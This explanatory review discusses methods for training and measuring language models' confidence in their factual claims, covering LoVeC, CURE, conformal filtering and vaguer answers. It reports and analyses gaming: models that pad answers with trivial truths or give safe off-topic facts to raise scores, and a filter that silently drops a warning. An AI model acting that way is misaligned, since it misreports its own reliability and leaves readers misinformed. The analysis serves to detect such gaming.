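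The comparison with LUQ favours the trained models, because they learned from thousands of labelled answers while LUQ's scores are raw. Liu and Wu showed how much a simple correction can improve raw scores. A fairer comparison is how well each method ranks sentences, which rescaling wouldn't change. Zhang and colleagues measure this with a rank correlation, where 1 means that the confidences and the factuality ratings put the sentences in the same order. On fixed text from Llama, GRPO and LUQ both scored 0.57 on WildHallu and 0.63 on PopQA, while on biographies GRPO scored 0.65 and LUQ 0.64. So GRPO taught Llama to put its confidence on the right scale, but not to spot errors better than LUQ could by sampling.

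The trained model is still useful because it writes its confidences along with the answer, which took about a twentieth of the time LUQ needed, and its confidence scale carried over to subjects outside the training data. The two methods also detect different errors. Averaging LUQ's scores with those of the DPO version raised Llama's correlation on biographies from 0.67 to 0.73, although it also raised the calibration error from 6.1% to 18.0%.

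Low calibration error alone would have been a poor test here. Untrained Llama had an error of only 6.0% on WildHallu, lower than the GRPO version's 8.2% on free text, but the untrained model's confidences were almost uncorrelated with whether its sentences were true (0.09).

Another experiment bears on dependence between claims. On fixed text, the model normally sees the confidences it gave to earlier sentences. When the researchers hid them, the GRPO version's correlation on WildHallu fell from 0.57 to 0.43 and its error rose from 2.5% to 4.4%. Zhang and colleagues think the earlier confidences act as an anchor that helps the model judge the current sentence. The model may also use them as a sign of how well it knows the topic. Or it may have done worse simply because it had never trained without them.

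### Training confidence and accuracy separately

LoVeC scores whole sentences, which can mix true and false claims. *Think Through Uncertainty* presents CURE, a method from April 2026 that scores each claim separately. The model first reasons about the question and explains how sure it is of each fact. It then lists atomic claims, each with a confidence from 0 to 1, and turns those above a chosen confidence into an answer. No outside program has to split the text into claims, because the model writes the list itself.

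In the first of three training stages, the model learns the format from about 3,000 examples. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for claims that are relevant, checkable and consistent with its reasoning.

The second stage trains confidence. The model writes four responses to each prompt, and the one with the worst Brier score becomes the rejected response in a DPO pair. A larger model makes the preferred response by correcting the confidences and the reasons given for them, leaving the claims unchanged.

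The third stage trains accuracy. The model gains 0.4 points for each true claim and loses 0.6 for each false one, so adding a claim raises its expected score only if the claim has more than a 60% chance of being true. This reward applies only to the words of the claims, not to the words and numbers that express confidence, so that the third stage doesn't undo the second.

The method's four benchmarks are FactBench (prompts that tend to produce errors), LongFact, biographies, and FactRBench, which measures how many of the expected facts an answer includes. The published gains of "up to 39.9%" in accuracy and 16.0% in AUROC are relative. The absolute gain in accuracy on biographies was 18.8 percentage points, from 47.1% with the method that Chen and colleagues used to reward factual answers to 65.9%. On FactBench, AUROC rose by 0.092, from 0.575 with an earlier calibration method to 0.667.

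| Llama 3.1 8B | Biographies: accuracy | Biographies: ECE | Biographies: AUROC | FactBench: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.7% | 0.124 | 0.691 | 0.541 |
| After learning the format from examples | 51.5% | 0.361 | 0.620 | 0.563 |
| After rewards for relevant, checkable claims | 49.2% | 0.438 | 0.618 | 0.605 |
| After training confidence | 64.7% | 0.195 | 0.688 | 0.648 |
| After training accuracy | 65.9% | 0.189 | 0.676 | 0.667 |

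On biographies, the trained model was more accurate than the original but worse calibrated, and its Brier score was worse (0.268 compared with 0.239). The paper attributes the original's better calibration to its uniformly low confidence, which happened to match its low accuracy. That could explain its ECE but not its AUROC, because uniform confidences can't rank claims. The original's confidences came from token probabilities, so the two models also differed in how their confidence was measured.

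Most of the accuracy gain on biographies came from the stage that trained confidence, even though the claims in each of its training pairs were identical. This is probably because the final answer leaves out claims with a confidence below 0.8, and better confidences improve this filter. The paper reports that the answers still covered about as many of the expected facts on FactRBench.

### Why one joint reward worked and another failed

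*Think Through Uncertainty* also tried to train both abilities at once with GRPO, as LoVeC does, but the results were poor. About 95% of the model's confidences were above 0.9, whether or not the claims were true. On FactBench, the AUROC was between 0.61 and 0.62, even when the model wrote 16 responses per prompt instead of four.

This reward gave the model no reason to make deliberate errors. Apart from a constant for each claim, it was the sum of correctness and the Brier score, which Tan and colleagues prove has this property. The paper instead attributes the failure to the learning signal. GRPO compares whole responses that contain different claims, so a response usually scores higher because more of its claims are true, and the model learns little about its confidences. As its accuracy improves, it can also get most of the reward by being confident about everything. Using GRPO to train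 confidence alone didn't help either, with an AUROC of 0.602.

LoVeC's success with a joint reward is therefore puzzling. Its bonus for a true sentence is at most 1.5 points out of about 33, whereas CURE's joint reward gives truth as much weight as the whole calibration term. LoVeC's log score also penalizes certainty about a falsehood much more heavily than the Brier score does. Either difference could explain LoVeC's success, but no one has tested both methods on the same model and prompts.

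The two papers agree more closely about DPO. In both, the model learns from pairs of responses that make the same statements with different confidences, and then writes freely in the test. So the freedom to choose claims obscures the signal about confidence during training, but researchers can remove that freedom from the training pairs and restore it afterwards.

### An attempt to repeat related results

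Other researchers have not yet repeated either result, and an October 2026 study gives reason to want replications. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five methods for training models to be more factual and could not fully reproduce the results of any of them. They also used each method to train Llama 3.1 8B, the main model in the CURE experiments, and compared the resulting models on the same prompts with the same checker. None was substantially more factual than the original model.

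On biographies, web searches supported 35.1% of the untrained model's claims. The highest figure after training was 37.4%, from a model that had learned to write a single short sentence with fewer than one supported claim on average. Chen and colleagues' method scored 34.2%. On a measure that combines precision and coverage and ignores irrelevant claims, it scored 0.342, slightly better than the untrained model's 0.325. But this version of the method used only a tenth of the original training steps, so the result doesn't refute the published gains.

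The study didn't include LoVeC or CURE, and its five methods don't train a confidence for every claim. It matters for CURE mainly because of what it found about the measurements:

- **The same model can get quite different scores.** Untrained Llama 3.1 8B had an accuracy of 45.7% on biographies in the CURE paper and 35.1% here, although both used VeriScore to check the claims. The ten-point difference is more than half the size of CURE's gain over Chen and colleagues' method, whose results the CURE paper took from the original publication.
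- **The checker rejects many true claims.** Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected.
- **The source of evidence matters more than the method.** Checking the biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web lowered the scores of models that wrote at length by about 20 points and changed their order.

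CURE used VeriScore both to correct the confidences in its training data and to grade the tests. If a third of VeriScore's rejections are wrong, a model trained this way partly learns to predict whether a web search will find support for a claim, rather than whether the claim is true.

LoVeC has less of this problem because it trained its GRPO versions with one checker and tested them with another. Two people also rated 312 sentences from WildHallu, and their average ratings correlated at 0.88 with GPT-4o's, nearly as high as their correlation with each other (0.91). But WildHallu supplies search results for each topic, and all of LoVeC's long-form tests ask for encyclopedic descriptions.

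### Larger models

The trained models in both papers have between 4 and 9 billion parameters, and there is little evidence on larger ones. The closest comparison is *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with a Brier-type reward and a log-type reward. One version of the model states a confidence for each step of its solution, though it learns only from whether the final answer was right.

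On hard contest problems, they measured how much the ratio of right to wrong improves when a model flags the steps it doubts. The small model gained 0.183 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.019 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its training in mathematics also carried over to short factual questions, where its calibration error was similar to that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer questions correctly. A model can therefore learn to judge its own answers without being very accurate, and at least some of that skill transfers to subjects it wasn't trained on.

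Newer commercial models state better-calibrated confidences than those did, at least for single questions. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the ECE was 0.198 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.086 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It fell from 0.124 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6. The trend isn't uniform, since Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had an ECE of 0.344. These models also know much more than an 8-billion-parameter Llama, so they should make fewer errors on the topics that LoVeC and CURE used. A convincing test would need harder pages and people to check them.

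## Whether calibration can be bought by saying less

A model can also improve its calibration score by writing claims that are easier to judge. Band and colleagues' model wrote less precise biographies after training, and CURE leaves out claims whose confidence falls below a chosen threshold. If the argument from free text is right, a model that goes far enough in this direction can score well without being useful.

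### Why safe claims score best

The expected Brier penalty of p(1 − p), which rewarded deliberate errors in Tan and colleagues' experiments, also rewards safe claims. It is 0.21 for a claim at 0.7 confidence and about 0.01 for one at 0.99, so a model can lower its average penalty by writing more claims that are nearly certain.

Suppose the chemist's biography contains 20 claims about dates and employers, all at a confidence of 0.7, and 14 of them are true. The ECE is zero, the Brier score is 0.21 and the AUROC is 0.5. The model then adds 80 trivial truths, such as that she was a person and that chemistry is a science, each with a confidence of 1. The ECE stays at zero, the Brier score falls to 0.042 and the AUROC rises to 0.93, because every trivial truth has a higher confidence than the six false claims. So AUROC, which detected the model that gave every claim the same confidence, doesn't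 detect padding.

Adding up the penalties instead of averaging them creates the opposite problem. Every uncertain claim then makes the score worse, so an empty response gets a perfect score.

### Three repairs

One remedy is to choose the questions in advance, as Band and colleagues did. Suppose someone writes 20 yes-or-no questions about the chemist's dates and employers, and a reader who finds no answer in the text gives a probability of 50%. The trivial truths don't improve the score because they answer none of the questions.

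Another repair is to reward coverage. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, do this when they test their models, using the full version of VeriScore. If a page has A claims and a search finds support for S of them, then

precision = S / A

recall = S / K, or 1 if S is larger than K

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

K, the expected number of true claims, is the median across all the models' answers in the same subject area. A page with three safe claims now scores badly. But F1 gives every claim equal weight, so padding a page with trivial true claims can still raise its score. F1 also rewards guessing. While S, the number of true claims, is below K, F1 equals 2S / (A + K), where A is the total number of claims. Adding a claim then raises the expected score whenever its chance of being true is more than half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.70, a page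 gains on average from any claim with more than a 35% chance of being true, even if the claim is probably false.

The remaining repair puts a price on errors. The model earns 1 point for a true claim, loses t / (1 − t) points for a false one, and gets nothing for leaving a claim out. The expected payoff of stating a claim is

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) = (p − t) / (1 − t),

which is positive only if p is above t. With t = 0.75, a false claim costs 3 points. A claim at 0.95 is worth 0.80 points on average and a claim at 0.8 is worth 0.20, while a claim at 0.6 loses 0.60. The model should state the first two and leave out the third. The training reward in *Think Through Uncertainty* is the same rule with t = 0.6 and a different unit.

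This payoff removes the incentive to write deliberate falsehoods and rewards the model for saying more than three safe things. Calibration matters under it even if the reader never sees a number. Luo and colleagues prove that if a confidence is wrong by at most ε, acting on it lowers the average score by at most ε times the sum of the gain and the loss. With t = 0.75 that sum is 4, so a model that states a 65% claim because it estimated 75% loses 0.4 points on average. But the payoff only requires the model to place each claim on the correct side of t. It doesn't reward telling the reader that one claim is at 0.95 and another at 0.8, so someone who wants those numbers needs a Brier term as well.

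The table applies each rule to three versions of the biography, with K = 20 and t = 0.75.

| Page | Average Brier score | Brier score on 20 fixed questions | F1 | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 claims at 0.7, of which 14 are true | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.70 | −4 |
| The same 20 claims and 80 trivial truths | 0.042 | 0.21 | 0.97 | 76 |
| Three trivial truths | 0 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 3 |

Of the three repairs, only the fixed questions give the padded page no advantage over the original. The other two require judging how much each claim is worth to the reader, and the claim that the chemist was a person would get a weight near zero. Filters such as Core try to remove uninformative claims before scoring, which amounts to giving each claim a weight of zero or one.

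### Deleting claims until the page is right

Some researchers have the model say less to try to control how likely its answer is to be correct. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, delete the least certain claims from an answer until all the remaining claims are correct with a probability that the user chooses. Liu and Wu's filter for biographies builds on this method.

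It works as follows:

1. GPT-4 writes an answer, splits it into claims, and scores each claim by how many of five other drafts support it.
2. For each of n practice prompts, people label the claims. The researchers then find the lowest cut-off that would have removed every false claim from that answer.
3. They sort these n cut-offs from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the failure rate the user will accept.
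4. For a new prompt, they delete every claim that scores below this cut-off, and GPT-4 merges the rest into prose.

Suppose there are 49 practice prompts and the user accepts a failure rate of 20%. The position is 50 × 0.8 = 40. The new prompt also has some lowest safe cut-off, which nobody knows. If the new prompt comes from the same source as the practice prompts, its cut-off is equally likely to take any of the 50 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 40 in 50 chance of being no higher than the chosen one, in which case all the remaining claims are true. In general,

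1 − α ≤ Pr(every remaining claim is true) ≤ 1 − α + 1 / (n + 1).

The proof assumes nothing about the scores. Random scores would give the same guarantee, but the method would then delete far more true claims. The proof does assume that the prompts are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as when someone draws them all from one pool. If users start asking about different things, the guarantee no longer applies.

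Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on 50 prompts from each of three datasets, and labelled the claims themselves because they had found many errors in crowdworkers' labels. About a quarter of GPT-4's original biographies were free of false or unverifiable claims. Deleting about half of the claims raised that share to about 80%. On questions that people had typed into Google, deleting a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points. On mathematics problems, deleting about a tenth of the claims produced a similar gain.

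Averaged over 1,000 random splits of the data, the results matched the targets closely, but in a single split the share of correct answers typically differed from the target by about nine points. Much of that is probably noise in the test, since the share in a sample of 25 answers with a true rate of 80% would typically vary by eight points anyway. Still, a company that sets its cut-off once, on a few dozen prompts, can't assume it has exactly its target reliability.

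The definition of success matters more here, because an answer with no claims counts as correct. A system that always declined to answer would therefore meet any target. Subjective statements were also labeled correct, so a vague compliment could stay in an answer. In one biography of a Colombian high jumper, all the claims were removed, which left a note that the model was uncertain and a recommendation to use a search engine.

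Another example worries me more because the meaning changed than because detail was lost. When asked about John Estes, GPT-4 had listed four people with that name and added that it couldn't tell which one the user meant.

The filtered answer describes only Sleepy John Estes, a blues guitarist. Every remaining claim is true, but the filter has removed the warning, so a user who meant the American football player of the same name would have no sign that anything was missing.

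### Keeping more of the page

A method whose guarantee holds on average can also delete the wrong amount on particular topics. Liu and Wu point out that a model may make more errors about local politicians than about national leaders. A single cut-off then leaves too many errors about local politicians and removes too much about national leaders.

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, let the cut-off depend on the kind of prompt, so the guarantee also holds within groups chosen in advance. They also train the scoring function to keep as many claims as possible. At a 90% target, this raised the share of claims kept from 24% to 39%, but about three in five were still removed.

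They also let the target vary. The system aims to keep 70% of the claims and reports the probability of correctness it can support at that length. These probabilities ranged from 50% to 85%. For a question about shingles, it kept more of the answer by lowering the guarantee from 90% to 63%. For biographies, they counted an answer as acceptable if it had no more than three false claims. The reported probability applies to the response as a whole, so the reader at least learns that one response is less reliable than another.

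Deleting claims causes a different problem when they depend on each other. For example, a proof missing its third step may be useless. The graph method in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* keeps a claim only if it also keeps the claims that support it. But as *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) notes, this method needs the true dependencies between claims, which may not be available in practice.

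*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) selects whole answers instead of editing them. The model writes 20 answers, and the system chooses among those that score above a cut-off, or says that it doesn't know. The system scores each claim on the assumption that the earlier claims are true, then multiplies these scores to get the answer's score. If the claim scores were perfectly calibrated, the product would be the probability that the whole answer is correct, and a user who wanted 80% reliability could set the cut-off at 0.8. Real scores are far from perfectly calibrated, so the researchers use labelled examples to set the cut-off.

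They compared this with their own version of Mohri and Hashimoto's filter, using Llama 3.3 70B on biographies and mathematics problems. Both methods met their targets. The filter removed claims fairly evenly across prompts, while the new method refused the hard prompts and kept full-length answers to the easy ones. On mathematics, the filter left many solutions incomplete once the target reached 60%, whereas the solutions the new method did give were complete more often as the target rose.

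On biographies, the comparison depended on how refusals were counted. The judge, GPT-5.4, rated the new method's answers above the filter's when the new method gave an answer. It still rated the filter higher overall, because it ranked a heavily cut biography above "I don't know". Emmenegger and colleagues warn that real users may rank these differently and that the value of a refusal depends on where people use the system.

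### Saying it less precisely

A model can also make a claim vaguer instead of dropping it. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, sample 100 answers to a question and start with the most common one. They add the answers closest to it in meaning until the set covers a chosen share of the samples. A language model then writes a statement that fits the answers in the set and excludes the rest. They use labelled examples to work out how large the share must be to reach a given accuracy.

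One question was where the performer Pepi Litman was born. The most common answer was Kyiv, which is wrong. A larger set of answers yielded "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine", which is also wrong, and a still larger set yielded a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine, which is right. On SimpleQA, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model became more accurate than GPT-4o by answering less specifically. It also beat a version of itself that refused uncertain questions, at a comparable level of caution.

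The statements became steadily less informative as their accuracy rose. The researchers measured this by estimating how surprising each statement would be to someone who knew only the question. Simply asking the model to be vaguer worked worse, because it tended to jump straight to statements with little content.

The threshold payoff alone doesn't determine how vague a claim should be. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that the chemist left her company in 1949, a 90% chance that she left in the 1940s, and near certainty that she left in the twentieth century. With t = 0.75, the expected payoffs are −0.60, 0.60 and almost 1, so the vaguest claim has the highest payoff. If the reader values the decade half as much as the year, and the century a tenth as much, the payoffs become −0.60, 0.30 and about 0.10, and the model should give the decade. If it were 95% sure of the year and 99% sure of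 the decade, the payoffs would be 0.80 and 0.48, and it should give the year. These weights produce sensible behaviour, but someone has to choose them.

A vague statement also discards information that a hedged one would keep. Suppose a reader has to forecast the exact year. If she knows only that there is a 90% chance of the 1940s, she would spread that 90% evenly and give each year 9%. If she also knows that 1949 has a 60% chance, she would give the other nine years about 3% each. If the model's probabilities are right, the extra detail improves her expected log score by about 0.84. Jiang and colleagues reply that hedges are open to interpretation and hard for other programs to use, while a vague statement is plainly true or false. That objection is fair for words such as "possibly", but much less so for percentages.

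### Thinking freely and answering cautiously

The methods above change an answer after the model has written it, or choose among several answers. Calibration-Aware Generation, the method in *Only Say What You Know*, trains a model to do the selection itself. The model reasons as freely as before, but marks each step as reliable or unreliable, and then writes an answer based on the steps it marked reliable.

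To make the training data, Luo and colleagues used VeriScore to measure the share of claims in each step that a web search supported. They labelled steps above a cut-off "reliable". GPT-5 then rewrote the original answer, removing or softening whatever depended on unreliable steps and adding nothing new. The models learned from 5,000 such examples. In a second stage, the smaller models also learned from the largest model in their family, which graded the smaller models' attempts token by token.

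The table shows the effect of the first stage, averaged over five benchmarks.

| Model | Precision: before, after | Recall: before, after | F1: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 55.1%, 64.1% | 75.0%, 68.7% | 60.6%, 63.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 60.2%, 70.8% | 79.4%, 73.1% | 65.6%, 69.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 62.7%, 72.5% | 79.9%, 78.8% | 67.5%, 73.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56.4%, 65.3% | 63.2%, 69.2% | 55.8%, 64.4% |
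| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.9%, 70.4% | 67.7%, 79.0% | 61.5%, 71.8% |

Precision rose by seven to eleven points for every model. Recall fell for the Qwen models and rose for the Llama models, which the researchers had first trained to reason before answering. The second stage recovered some of the lost recall, bringing Qwen3 8B back to 76.8%. Training Llama 3.1 8B with a reward for precision, detail and relevance instead raised its recall to 80.6% but left its precision at 63.0%, which is consistent with a reward for detail encouraging guessing.

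The recall figures probably understate how much the shorter answers leave out. Qwen3 14B's answers became 61% shorter, while its recall fell by about one point. If the answers contain as many claims per word as before, the number of true claims fell by more than half. Either the new answers are much denser, or recall misses a good part of the loss because it doesn't count true claims beyond K.

Some evidence suggests that the models learned more than brevity. Qwen3 14B's F1 on biographies was 43.5% before training, 48.1% after training on the shortened answers without reliability labels, and 54.7% after training on the same answers with the labels. Switching labels from unreliable to reliable made the answers longer, and the opposite switch made them shorter, so the labels affect what the model includes.

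This isn't quite evidence of calibration, though. The labels are categories, not probabilities, and the researchers tested how well the labels rank better-supported steps above worse-supported ones. They also used VeriScore for both training and testing, as CURE's developers did, so some of the improvement may come from avoiding true claims that are hard to find on the web.

### Gaming or honest writing

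Whether a model is cheating when it chooses safer claims depends on what it was supposed to do. A careful biographer who can't confirm a date leaves it out or gives the decade, and nobody accuses her of gaming her accuracy. If a model is supposed to write this way, the conformal methods and Calibration-Aware Generation teach it good practice, and its higher scores are deserved because readers encounter fewer false claims.

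The opposing view starts from the model that answered a question about Leon Wildes with facts about immigration law. Those facts were also true and safe, but the model hadn't become better at judging what it knew about him, and a user who wanted to know about him was no better off than with no answer.

I think the two cases differ in whether the choice would still make sense with no score involved.

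A biographer omits a doubtful date because a wrong date would hurt the reader more than a missing one. Adding facts about immigration law helps only the score. The threshold payoff quantifies this distinction. If a reader loses three times as much from an error as she gains from a truth, the writer should omit a claim held with 0.6 confidence. A historian collecting leads to check might set the threshold t at 0.3, and would then want that claim included.

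An honest writer also says what she has left out. The filtered answer about John Estes doesn't do this, even though it contains no false claim. CURE's final answers show a confidence beside each claim they keep, which helps the reader with those claims but doesn't show which ones the model dropped. A sentence such as "the sources I know disagree about when she left the company" would add little length, but a score that counts only factual claims doesn't reward the model for writing it.

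Researchers can check for gaming by having readers forecast the answers to the same questions from pages the model wrote before and after training. If the new pages lead to better forecasts, their claims are well chosen, however few there are. If the score on the model's own claims improves but the forecasts do not, training has only made the claims easier. None of the studies of deletion or vagueness described here ran this test with human readers, and Emmenegger and colleagues name human judgments of partial answers and refusals as a natural next step.
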